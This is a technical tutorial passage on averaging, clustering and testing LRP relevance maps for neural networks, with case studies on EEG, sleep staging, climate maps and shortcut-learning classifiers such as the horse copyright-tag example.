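For ResNet-50 with 100 recoloured copies, the median distance for the squared gradient was 1,796 times that for LRP-αβ with β = 0 and 279 times that for β = 1. Most of this gap came from the scale of the numbers, since the ratios fell to 3.0 and 1.3 after the researchers rescaled each average to the same length. With 25 copies, LRP with β = 1 did slightly worse than the squared gradient, with a ratio of 0.9. LRP averages therefore often settled faster, but by much less than the raw ratios would imply. Different photographs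 also vary more than recoloured copies of one photograph, so a dataset average may need more samples than these experiments used.

Fast convergence alone does not justify choosing a rule. The limits for LRP-αβ do not depend on the size of the weights, and Binder and colleagues use this property to explain why LRP maps respond weakly to the randomisation test described earlier. The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* adds that maps become less faithful if β is too high or γ is too low.

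#### Standard errors

A more practical estimate of the error uses the observed variation. The standard error of a pixel's mean relevance is the standard deviation of its relevance across samples divided by √m. For a pixel with a mean relevance of 0.0040 and a standard deviation of 0.0060 over 200 samples, the standard error is 0.0060/√200 = 0.0004, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0032 to 0.0048. Correcting for tests on 784 pixels widens the interval to about 0.0023 to 0.0057, but the whole interval is still above the average of 0.0013. This calculation assumes that the mean is approximately normally distributed, so it is less reliable for pixels that rarely receive any relevance.

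Both methods require independent samples, and many datasets contain repeated measurements from the same people. The sleep study had 42,218 samples but only 22 participants. If N samples come in groups of k and any two in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent samples is approximately

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With about 1,919 samples per person and a correlation of only 0.1 between maps from the same person, the 42,218 samples are equivalent to about 219 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to average each person's maps first, then calculate the standard error across people. The same applies to overlapping sections of a recording and to successive years from one climate simulation.

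#### Split-half agreement

A standard error describes one pixel at a time. To judge a whole map, the user can divide the samples randomly into two halves, average each half and calculate the correlation, r, between the two averages. All samples from one person should go into the same half. The average over the full dataset is more reliable than the average over either half, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates its reliability as 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.80 gives a reliability of 0.89.

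High agreement means that another set of similar samples would probably give a similar average, but the average may not describe any of them. For example, if each half contains equal numbers of samples like (3, 1) and (1, 3), both halves average to (2, 2). Agreement can also stay low however many series the user adds. With the randomly placed event, both averages are almost flat, so their correlation reflects only the remaining noise.

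### Brain responses to inverted faces

*Deep learning applied to EEG source-data* (Borra, Bossi and colleagues, 2023) used averaged LRP maps to study why people find upside-down faces harder to recognise. Twenty-three participants looked at upright and inverted pictures of faces, bodies and houses. From the EEG, the researchers estimated the activity of 68 brain regions at 100 time steps in the half second after each picture appeared. Small convolutional networks then used this activity to classify the picture as upright or inverted.

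The researchers trained each network on 22 people and tested it on the remaining one. They did this for each of the 23 people with ten random seeds, which produced 230 networks for each type of picture. The networks were correct for 69% of faces and 67% of bodies, but only 55% of houses, where guessing would give 50%.

The aggregation procedure had four steps:

1. For each inverted picture in the test data, apply LRP-ε to the score for "inverted" and keep the signs.
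2. Average the maps over all inverted pictures of the same type shown to the same person, about 15 on average.
3. Average the results over the ten random seeds, which leaves one map per person.
4. For each brain region, take the highest relevance between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and compare the regions statistically across the 23 people.

All the samples belong to one class, so their signed relevance does not cancel out in the average as it does in the linear example. Averaging within each person first also keeps the tests from counting every picture as an independent observation.

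Relevance for faces and bodies was highest between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when a well-known brain response to faces occurs. A region counted as important if its relevance was above the average across regions, not significantly different from that of the highest-ranking region, and significantly different from its own relevance for houses. The lateral occipital cortex and two parietal regions met these conditions for both faces and bodies, and three other regions met them only for faces. Earlier research had linked several of these areas to the perception of faces or objects.

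The timing result is better supported than the ranking of regions, because it agrees with independent knowledge about the brain response. The ranking uses the highest value in a time window, which favours regions with noisier relevance, since noise raises the maximum. The 23 maps are also not fully independent, because any two people's networks shared 21 of their 22 training participants. Finally, a network that barely performs above chance on houses has learned little about them, so the comparison with houses partly reflects the difference in accuracy.

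### Which signal identifies a sleep stage

In their sleep study, Ellis and colleagues compared the importance of brain activity, eye movements and muscle activity. A brain wave can occur at any of the 3,000 time steps in a sample, so averaging the relevance of each time step across samples would mean little. They instead calculated each signal's percentage of the total absolute relevance. They did this separately for each combination of true and predicted sleep stage in each of ten test sets, then took the median across the sets.

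One comparison covered three settings: LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, and two versions of LRP-ε. Brain activity generally had the most relevance. For correctly recognised NREM1 samples, however, eye movements ranked first under two of the three settings, so which signal ranks first for this stage depends partly on the propagation rule.

The overall ranking also hid differences between people and over time. Across the whole dataset, brain activity had the most relevance for samples of wakefulness, but eye movements had more in the first 20 minutes of one participant's recording. Ellis and colleagues then tested whether the relevance shares varied with age, sex and a sleeping drug, and found the most associations for sex. The tests used the relevance shares of individual samples from 15 women and 7 men, so a few unusual participants could account for some of these associations. The comparison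 between the drug and a placebo is better designed, because every participant was recorded once with each.

### Climate maps on a fixed grid

Climate data don't have the alignment problem, but researchers must still decide which samples to average together. In *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network*, Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise the decade of a global map of annual temperatures. Each map had 4,050 grid points and came from one of 29 simulations covering 1920 to 2099. The simulations differed in their natural variability and climate models, so the network had to find signs of change that were reliable despite these differences. They trained it on 23 simulations and tested it on the other six.

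The researchers applied LRP to the decade with the highest probability. As a check, they also explained every decade's probability separately and added up the maps, which led to similar conclusions. The regions that indicated change varied over time, so a single average over the whole period would have merged signs of change from different decades. They also found the patterns in real observations.

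Grouping the maps by period leaves fewer maps for each average. The simulations contain 5,220 annual maps but only 29 for any one year, and only six of those come from simulations not used to train the network. Barnes and colleagues also trained the network with a penalty on large weights, which spreads relevance over more grid points, so the size of a highlighted region depends on this penalty as well as on the climate.

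*Testing the Reliability of Interpretable Neural Networks in Geoscience* (2019) compares average relevance maps with individual ones for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large area of tropical storms that travels eastward over several weeks. The network identified the oscillation's phase from satellite measurements of the heat that the Earth radiates into space. The average maps for winter and summer captured the oscillation's main structures in each season. But the maps for four days in the same phase differed, and the paper concludes that the oscillation's nonlinear behaviour appears mainly in what makes each event unique. The seasonal averages are useful for checking that the network has learned the known pattern, but a researcher who wants to understand a particular event needs the map for that day.

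## Grouping relevance maps to find distinct strategies

The differences that make an average misleading can also be informative. If a network handles some samples differently from others, their relevance maps should form groups, which the user can study separately. In the example network, samples like (3, 1) have high relevance on x₁ and slightly negative relevance on x₂, while samples like (1, 3) have the reverse. A scatter plot shows both groups because there are only two inputs, but the user needs a clustering algorithm to find groups in maps with thousands of pixels.

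Researchers often call a group of similar relevance maps a strategy. The term means only that relevance falls on similar things in many samples, and doesn't imply that the network switches between separate procedures.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It applies spectral clustering, a standard method that groups items through a graph of their similarities, to LRP maps:

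1. Compute a relevance map for every sample of interest, usually all samples of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, for example by adding up the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and rescale them if their totals differ widely.
3. Build a graph that links each map to the k maps most similar to it.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. They indicate how many groups there are.
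5. Assign each map to a group by running a simple clustering algorithm, such as k-means, on the eigenvectors.
6. Look at examples from each group and work out what they have in common.

In the original study, grid sizes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells led to qualitatively the same results.

Six samples of the example network are enough to show steps 2 to 4. Each map is divided by the sum of its absolute relevances.

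| Sample | LRP-0 map | Rescaled map |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (6, −1) | (0.86, −0.14) |
| (4, 1) | (8, −1) | (0.89, −0.11) |
| (3, 0.5) | (6, −0.5) | (0.92, −0.08) |
| (1, 3) | (−1, 6) | (−0.14, 0.86) |
| (1, 4) | (−1, 8) | (−0.11, 0.89) |
| (0.5, 3) | (−0.5, 6) | (−0.08, 0.92) |

With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of each map are the other two maps of its kind, so the graph consists of two separate triangles. The matrix in step 4 is the graph Laplacian:

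L = D − W

W contains a 1 for every pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair. D is a diagonal matrix containing each map's number of links. The row of L for the sample (3, 1) is therefore (2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0).

Multiplying L by a vector replaces each map's value with its number of links times that value, minus the sum of its neighbours' values. If the vector is 1 for the maps in one triangle and 0 for the others, the result is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 inside the triangle and 0 outside it, so the vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Each separate group supplies one such vector, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. Here the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3.

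Groups in real data are rarely separate. If a single link joined the two triangles, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only the first is zero, but the large jump from the second to the third, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which makes eigenvalues comparable between classes with different numbers of samples. They could then rank all classes by their second eigenvalue. A low value means that the maps almost split into separate groups, so the class is worth inspecting.

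### The horse classifier and the source tag

The best-known result of SpRAy concerns the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. This model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier that summarises the statistics of small local patterns. The researchers trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object, and compared it with a neural network fine-tuned on similar data. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5% and the network 81.6%. Average precision measures how well a model ranks images of a class above all others, and these similar scores did not show that the models worked differently.

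About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag near the bottom edge. SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's maps for "horse":

- a horse with its rider
- the source tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping
- the source tag in wide photographs

The maps that highlight the tag probably formed two groups because resizing them to a common shape moved the tag to different places. When the researchers clustered the photographs themselves or the neural network's maps, the eigenvalues indicated only one connected group. The tag covers few pixels, so it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominated the Fisher vector classifier's maps.

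To confirm the finding, the researchers edited photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized a horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier predicted "horse". The same dependence on the tag appeared across the test set, which makes it less likely that the edited pictures were just lucky choices. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, and the neural network showed no such difference.

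SpRAy also exposed an error the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye. The neural network needed square images, so a program filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the photograph's border pixels. For "aeroplane", one small group of maps had most of their relevance on these filled strips. Aeroplanes often appear against a plain sky, so repeating the border pixels produces plain strips above and below the photograph.

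The researchers tested this by filling the space in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes, and random noise lowered it most. In photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score. The network therefore used the strips, although other measurements showed that it relied mainly on the aeroplanes.

Medical researchers have since adopted the method. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies it to networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The shortcut comes from skull-stripping, a routine preparation step that removes everything but the brain from the image. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) adds a step that warps each relevance map to a standard brain, so that each position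 corresponds to the same anatomical location in every patient. It computes the maps with the rule α = 1, β = 0, which can produce maps that depend only weakly on the class being explained. Some groups might therefore reflect differences between brains more than differences between decisions.

### Following a feature through hidden channels

SpRAy compares maps position by position. This works for a tag that stays in one corner, but two maps that highlight a horse's head in different places look unrelated. A single group, like the one for the neural network's horse maps, therefore does not prove that there is a single strategy.

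Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, follow features through the hidden layers instead. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which applies one filter at every position in the image. A channel often responds to something recognisable, such as fur or a red spot, which the researchers call a concept. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) starts like ordinary LRP. At a chosen hidden layer, it sets the relevance of all channels to zero except the selected ones, and then continues to the input:

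R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributes to the weighted sum zⱼ of neuron j, and δⱼ is 1 if j belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise.

In the example network at (3, 2), selecting h₁ gives the map (6, −2), and selecting h₂ gives (−3, 4). These maps are the messages from the worked example, and the ordinary LRP-0 map is their sum.

Summing a channel's relevance over all positions removes the effect of movement. In the earlier series with a short event, the relevance of time step 3 fell from 6 to 1 when the event shifted by one step, but the total relevance of the filter's channel was 7 in both cases.

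#### What a channel stands for

A channel has no label, so users have to infer its meaning from examples. They usually look at the samples that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximization, which picks the samples in which the channel has the most relevance for a given class.

The two criteria can disagree because a channel may be active and still count against the class. In one version of VGG-16, four neighbouring channels responded to buttons and keys. For "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance, but the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed.

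Achtibat and colleagues used the method to trace a watermark through ImageNet. In a photograph of a safe, relevance lay on a band across the middle, where there was faint white lettering. Several channels, including channel 361, responded to the lettering. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant of these channels one by one and found that the lettering contributed to the prediction but did not determine it.

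They then searched for other classes in which channel 361 was highly relevant, and found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. But the channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, which are legitimate evidence for their classes. Deleting the channel to remove the shortcut could therefore damage correct predictions.

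#### A test with people

To test whether such explanations help users, Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, only one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. They recruited 25 participants online for each explanation method, showed them explanations of images with the border, and asked whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
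|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from a late convolutional layer, came second, and ordinary LRP maps did worse. CRP's overall accuracy was significantly higher, statistically, than that of every other method, but participants rated its explanations as the least clear. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, although they did little better than chance.

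Because the participants knew which artefact to look for, the study supports CRP as a way to check a suspicion, but it doesn't measure how often people would discover an unknown shortcut. Even with CRP, the participants concluded that the border had an influence in 27% of the cases where it had none.

### Prototypes and labelled concepts

Clustering can use the total relevance of each channel instead of the relevance of each pixel. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) describe each prediction by listing the relevance of every channel in one layer. For each class, they fit a Gaussian mixture model, which treats these lists as points drawn from several bell-shaped clouds. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, illustrated by the training sample closest to it.

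The prototypes of ImageNet classes revealed several problems. Some showed mislabelled objects, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in the class "passenger car". Others showed possible shortcuts, such as cats in cardboard boxes, dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves behind fences. In some classes, blurred images formed their own prototypes.

The method can also be applied to a new prediction. The mixture model gives the likelihood of the prediction's list of relevances, and a low likelihood marks the prediction as unusual. Subtracting the nearest prototype from that list shows which relevances are higher or lower than is typical. In one example, the network recognised a flamingo with less relevance on red colour and more on water than is typical for that prototype. An unusual prediction may still be correct, but a user can use these differences to decide what to check.

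A concept may be spread over many channels rather than represented by a single one. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, therefore start from labelled images with and without a concept, such as a wheel. They calculate a direction that separates the two sets in the network's activations, then project the relevance onto that direction before passing it down to the pixels. The projection breaks conservation, so the relevance in the resulting map no longer adds up to the score. The method also requires the user to name the concept in advance. In tests on two object detectors, the maps depended heavily on how well the chosen direction captured the concept.

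### Rankings, errors and activation patterns

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) groups samples by a different property, the order in which each explanation ranks the input features. Its method, global attribution mapping, is meant for tables whose columns have a fixed meaning. It takes the absolute values of each sample's attributions and rescales them to add up to 1. Two samples are far apart if they rank important features in a different order. The algorithm then forms K groups and represents each by its most central sample.

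In a test with known answers, only feature A predicted the class in 75% of the samples, and only feature B did so in the rest. The method found two groups, containing 72% and 28% of the samples, and gave the right feature a weight of 0.94 in one and 0.87 in the other. This shows it can recover clearly separate groups, though the test had only two features. The attributions came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each sample, but LRP maps could replace them.

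Engineers can also cluster only the samples that a network gets wrong. The HUDD method clusters them by LRP maps of the hidden layers and selects the layer that produces the tightest groups. Engineers then inspect a few images per group to find the cause of the errors, such as a bag in a child seat. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2024) compared 99 combinations of features and clustering algorithms on six applications, most of them related to driving. The best combination grouped images by features from a network pretrained on other photographs and didn't use relevance. On average, 94.3% of the images in a group shared the same cause.

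This result seems to conflict with the horse case, where clustering the photographs revealed nothing. The difference may be that Attaoui and colleagues introduced faults such as poor lighting, which change the whole image, while the source tag was small. Clustering images is a sensible first way to sort errors, but it can miss a detail that only the model relies on.

*Interpreting deep neural networks with sample sets* (Venter, 2022) groups samples of a class that switch on the same neurons in a chosen layer and computes one LRP map for each set. In the example network, (3, 2), (4, 2.5) and (6, 4) form such a set because both hidden neurons are on for all three. For handwritten digits, the set maps closely resembled those of individual samples. Four sets from one layer contained between 103 and 637 images each. This grouping needs neither a distance measure nor a chosen number of clusters.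 But it puts (2, 1.01) and (2, 0.99) in different sets even though their outputs are the same, because a barely active neuron switches off between them.

### What grouping leaves to the user

#### The number of groups

Eigenvalues clearly indicate the number of groups only if the groups are well separated. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4, the eigengap indicates four groups. At 0.8, the curves overlap so much that there is no clear gap. The horse maps had noticeable gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue, so even in this well-known case there was some choice in the number of groups.

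Global attribution mapping chooses a starting value for K, the number of groups, using the silhouette score, which compares distances within groups to distances between them. With the mixture models of Dreyer and colleagues, the user has to set the number. Repeating the clustering with several values is a practical way to check which groups persist.

#### The distance measure

The definition of similarity depends on the question. The table compares three pairs of samples from the example network. The ranking distance, a weighted version of Kendall's tau, is one of the two that Ibrahim and colleagues propose.

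| Samples | Distance between raw maps | After rescaling | Ranking distance | Neurons on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) and (6, 4) | 3.61 | 0 | 0 | Same |
| (3, 2) and (3, 1) | 4.24 | 0.60 | 0 | Different |
| (3, 2) and (2, 3) | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Same |

The raw maps of (3, 2) and (6, 4) are far apart only because one output is twice the other. The ranking distance between (3, 2) and (3, 1) is zero because x₁ ranks first in both, although x₂ supports the output in one and opposes it in the other. The ranking distance between (3, 2) and (2, 3) is not zero, although the network applies the same linear model to both. Keeping the signs and removing differences in scale therefore helps the groups reflect how the network works, but some groups will probably still reflect only differences in the inputs.

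#### Rare strategies

SpRAy's graph links each sample to its k nearest neighbours, which limits how small a separate group can be. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of samples, which is about 7 for 1,000 samples. If seven or fewer samples share a strategy, each must have at least one neighbour outside the group, so the group cannot be fully separate. A lower k would allow smaller groups to separate, but it would also split large groups by chance.

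Rare samples matter most when the aim is to repair a model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods for removing shortcuts from image classifiers. Four of them require labels showing which samples contain the misleading feature, so the researchers tested each of these with both the true labels and labels from SpRAy. They made the shortcut so reliable in the training data that very few samples contradicted it, as can happen with small medical datasets. SpRAy performed poorly with this imbalance and with complex features. The fifth method, which does not require these labels, was the most consistently effective. Delzer and Bender still know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for identifying the affected samples, apart from labelling by hand.

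Clustering only the errors can make a rare strategy easier to find, because the strategy then accounts for a larger share of the samples. In the driving-related tests, the best combinations remained reliable for causes behind less than 10% of the failures. Clustering errors works only if the strategy leads to errors in the available data, whereas the source tag helped the classifier answer correctly.

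#### The name of a group

An algorithm groups the relevance maps, and a person decides what the maps in each group have in common. Looking only at the images can lead that person to identify the wrong strategy. For example, both PASCAL VOC models recognised horses better in photographs with hurdles, but the maps showed that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The neural network responded to the horses and riders, which hurdle photographs often show from the front in mid-jump.

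The name also depends on which examples the user looks at. For channel 361, the samples with the highest activation suggested white strokes, and those with the highest relevance suggested written characters. Neither name covers the puma's whiskers, which appeared only when the researchers looked at other classes. Before naming a group or channel, a user should look at random members as well as the strongest ones, and at samples from several classes.

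## Checking that the network uses what the maps highlight

Averages and groups of relevance maps show where LRP tends to place relevance. To find out whether the network depends on the highlighted parts of the input, a user has to change the input and see whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they removed the source tag from a photograph of a horse. The amount of testing needed depends on what the user wants to claim.

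### Three claims and their evidence

A user who sees relevance on the source tag might make any of these claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The tag raised the horse score in this photograph | A relevance map of the photograph, and its score without the tag |
| Reliance | The classifier depends on tags to recognise horses | Changes in score and accuracy after removing or adding tags in many photographs |
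| Information | Tags are more common in photographs of horses than in others | A count of tags in each class, which doesn't require a network |

LRP addresses how much each input contributes to a prediction. Showing that an input is informative, or that it affects accuracy over the whole dataset, requires separate evidence. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training sample and a network computes ReLU(2x₁), then x₂ carries as much information as x₁, but the network doesn't rely on it. A rare feature can contribute a lot to one prediction and still have almost no effect on accuracy over the whole dataset.

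Published work often assumes that a network relies on a region because the region contributed to its score, without testing this. In the paper with the scooter example, Samek and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside the box around the object for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007. Most relevance for aeroplanes and sheep fell inside the box, while chairs and sofas had much more outside it. They concluded that context matters more for indoor objects. This is plausible, and a user could test it by covering the surroundings in many photographs and checking whether the scores for chairs fall more than those for aeroplanes.

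None of the three claims is about cause and effect in the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists statements from applied studies that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature with a higher score matters more for the underlying phenomenon. Another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, which confuses the feature's contribution to the prediction with the prediction's sensitivity to the feature.

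### The deletion test

The most common check of a relevance map is the deletion test, also called pixel flipping or region perturbation:

1. Divide the input into regions, such as small squares of pixels, and add up the relevance in each.
2. Rank the regions from most to least relevant.
3. Replace the top region with uninformative values and record the target output.
4. Leave that region as it is, replace the next one, and continue down the ranking.
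5. Plot the output against the number of replaced regions.
6. Repeat the test with the regions in random order, and average the curves over many samples.

If the ranking reflects what the network used, replacing regions in ranked order should lower the output faster than replacing them in random order. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values from a uniform distribution. They replaced the first 100 squares, about 16% of a 224 × 224 pixel image, in 5,040 images from each of three datasets.

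A common summary of the curve is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in the output over all steps:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ (f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)),  for k = 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the sample after k replacements and L is the total number of replacements. If the replacement values are random, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also averages over them.

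The example network has only two possible orders. For the sample (3, 2), with zero as the replacement value, the results are:

| Order | Output at start | After one deletion | After both | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, as LRP-0 ranks them | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2.00 |
| x₂ first | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Random (average of both) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |

The LRP-0 ranking beats random order. In the image experiments, Samek and colleagues found that LRP explained the classifications better than the size of the gradient or deconvolution, an older method that projects activations back to the pixels.

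#### What the ranking leaves out

The deletion test uses only the order of the regions, so multiplying the largest relevance by ten would not change the result. A measure called infidelity also takes the sizes into account. It is the average squared difference between the relevance of the deleted inputs and the resulting fall in the output. In the example, the relevance of x₁ is 3 and the output falls by 1, which gives a squared error of 4. The relevance of x₂ is 2, but the output rises by 1, which gives 9. Deleting both gives no error, because the relevances add up to the output. If each deletion is equally likely, the infidelity is 13/3, or about 4.3. A map can therefore conserve relevance and rank the inputs correctly but still poorly predict the effect of removing one of them.

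The best-ranked method can also depend on the measure, as it did for AttnLRP and CP-LRP on short reviews. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which the method that ranked highest on one faithfulness measure often ranked lowest on another. They advise using several measures and reporting where the results differ.

### Replacement values and unrealistic inputs

No replacement value is neutral for every network. A black square can look like an object, and a grey one like fog or a wall. The network that treated plain strips of padding as evidence for "aeroplane" could respond similarly to a plain square. When the score falls, the user can't tell whether the square removed evidence the network was using or the network is reacting to an image unlike any in its training data.

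The comparison with random order only partly controls for this. Squares with high relevance tend to lie together on the object, while random squares are scattered across the image, so the two orders damage the image in different ways.

Inpainting makes the inputs more realistic by using a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* mentions it as an improvement on grey patches, which can create visual artefacts. But the generative model also needs checking, because if it is given the front half of a horse, it may draw the back half again, and the test then removes nothing.

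An insertion test starts from a blurred image, restores the most relevant regions first and records how quickly the score rises. The result depends on the starting image, just as deletion depends on the replacement value. It therefore helps to run the test with two or three replacements, such as the mean, a blur and random values. If the ranking beats random order with only one of them, the result probably reflects the replacement more than the network.

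### Retraining after deletion

Remove and retrain, or ROAR, trains a new network on the altered data, so a fall in accuracy is less likely to come from inputs unlike those the network was trained on. For example, the user might delete the most relevant 10% of pixels from every training and test image, train a new network, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with 10% of their pixels deleted at random. A similar test, keep and retrain, deletes everything except the most relevant pixels.

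Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests but say its main limitation is the computation required, since every point on the curve requires training a new network. A more basic problem is that ROAR tests these new networks rather than the one the user wanted to explain. For example, suppose the original network computes ReLU(2x₁) on data where x₁ and x₂ are always equal. LRP correctly assigns all relevance to x₁. If the user deletes x₁ and retrains, the new network learns to use x₂ and is just as accurate, so the correct map would score poorly under ROAR.

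The positions of the deleted pixels can also reveal the class. If a map follows the strokes of a handwritten digit, deleting the pixels it ranks highest leaves a gap in the shape of the digit, and a new network can learn to recognize the digit from that gap. ROAR therefore tests whether the remaining data still contain information about the target, which makes it a poor test of what the original network relied on.

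### What changes for time series

Neighbouring time steps usually have similar values, so replacing a single value either creates an artificial jump or changes very little. Suppose a smooth temperature series contains the values 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. Replacing the middle value with 0 creates a spike about 50 times larger than the normal change between steps, and a network that detects sudden events may respond to it. Replacing it with the average of its neighbours, also 5.1, leaves the series unchanged.

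The usual remedy is to delete windows of several time steps. A window should be at least as long as the values stay similar, or the steps around it will still contain much of the deleted information. The user can fill the window with a straight line between its ends, which avoids jumps, or with the same window from another sample, which keeps the normal amount of fluctuation but may create jumps at the ends. A straight line also removes any oscillation in the window, so deleting frequencies is a better test than deleting time steps for a network that recognises oscillations.

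For a fair comparison, the random order must use windows of the same length as the relevance order. Deleting 50 individual steps at random from a series of 1,000 leaves about 48 gaps, while the 50 most relevant steps may form a single block. The scattered gaps disturb the series in many more places, so random order could lower the output faster even if the relevance map is correct.

### A ranking for each sample or one for all

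The deletion test normally ranks the regions separately in each sample, so it checks a separate claim about contribution for each one. To test whether the network relies on particular pixels or time steps across samples, the user can average the maps, rank the inputs by average relevance and delete them in that order in every sample. The averaged maps should come from samples that are not used in the test.

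The gap between the two results measures how far the claim holds across the dataset. In the example network, deleting x₁ from (3, 1) lowers the output from 5 to 2, while deleting x₂ raises it to 6. For (1, 3), the two effects are swapped. The table shows the average fall in output after one deletion for different mixes of the two samples.

| Share of samples like (3, 1) | Ranking for each sample | One ranking for all | Random order |
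|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A simple summary is the share of the improvement over random order that the single ranking keeps:

(one ranking − random) / (ranking for each sample − random)

This gives 100%, 60% and 0% for the three mixes. With equal numbers of both samples, the statement "the network relies mainly on x₁" is no better than a guess, even though each map is informative. The ratio is meaningless if the ranking for each sample doesn't beat random order either.

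A large gap can also appear when the network uses the same feature in every sample but the feature's position varies. If a short event can occur anywhere in a series, the average map is flat and a single ranking rarely finds the event, even though the network responds to it every time. For features that move, the user should align the samples first or delete something that stays the same, such as a frequency or a hidden channel.

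### Why low relevance does not prove disuse

Suppose a network computes f = max(x₁, x₂). For the sample (3, 2), the output is 3, and a rule that gives all relevance to the largest value produces the map (3, 0). Deleting x₁ lowers the output only to 2, because x₂ is then the maximum. LRP-0 gives the same map if the network computes the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), because x₂ receives 2 units of relevance directly and −2 through the ReLU.

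The map correctly shows which value became the output, but the network does not ignore x₂. For the sample (2, 3), x₂ has all the relevance. Even at (3, 2), x₂ limits how much the output changes if x₁ is lost. The Shapley values for that sample are (2, 1), which give x₂ credit for this effect. A user who wants to discard inputs, for example to save the cost of a sensor, should test this by removing all the low-relevance inputs together and measuring accuracy over the whole dataset.

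Deleting inputs one at a time can also miss redundancy. For the input (3, 3), the example network outputs 6 and the LRP-0 map is (3, 3). Deleting either input leaves the output at 6, which would suggest that neither matters, but deleting both lowers the output to 0.

Recordings with many similar time steps often contain redundant information. Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables*, explain how this affects attribution. If several steps carry the same information, a well-trained network's output may hardly change when one of them does, because the others already determine the answer. LRP, gradients and single-step occlusion can then give that step a low score, even though it would reveal a lot about the target on its own.

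### Suppressor variables

High relevance can also mislead. Suppose one sensor records a signal s together with noise n, and another records only the noise:

x₁ = s + n,  x₂ = n,  f = x₁ − x₂ = s

The network recovers the signal s exactly by subtracting the noise n. Its relevance map for the inputs (x₁, x₂) is (s + n, −n). If s is 1 and n is 4, the map is (5, −4), so the relevance of x₂ is almost as large in magnitude as that of x₁, although x₂ contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable.

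To see how such an input behaves over a dataset, suppose two classes have equally many samples, s is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and n is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The sign of f then gives the class.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute relevance | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| Accuracy of the network after setting the input to zero | 50% | 69% |
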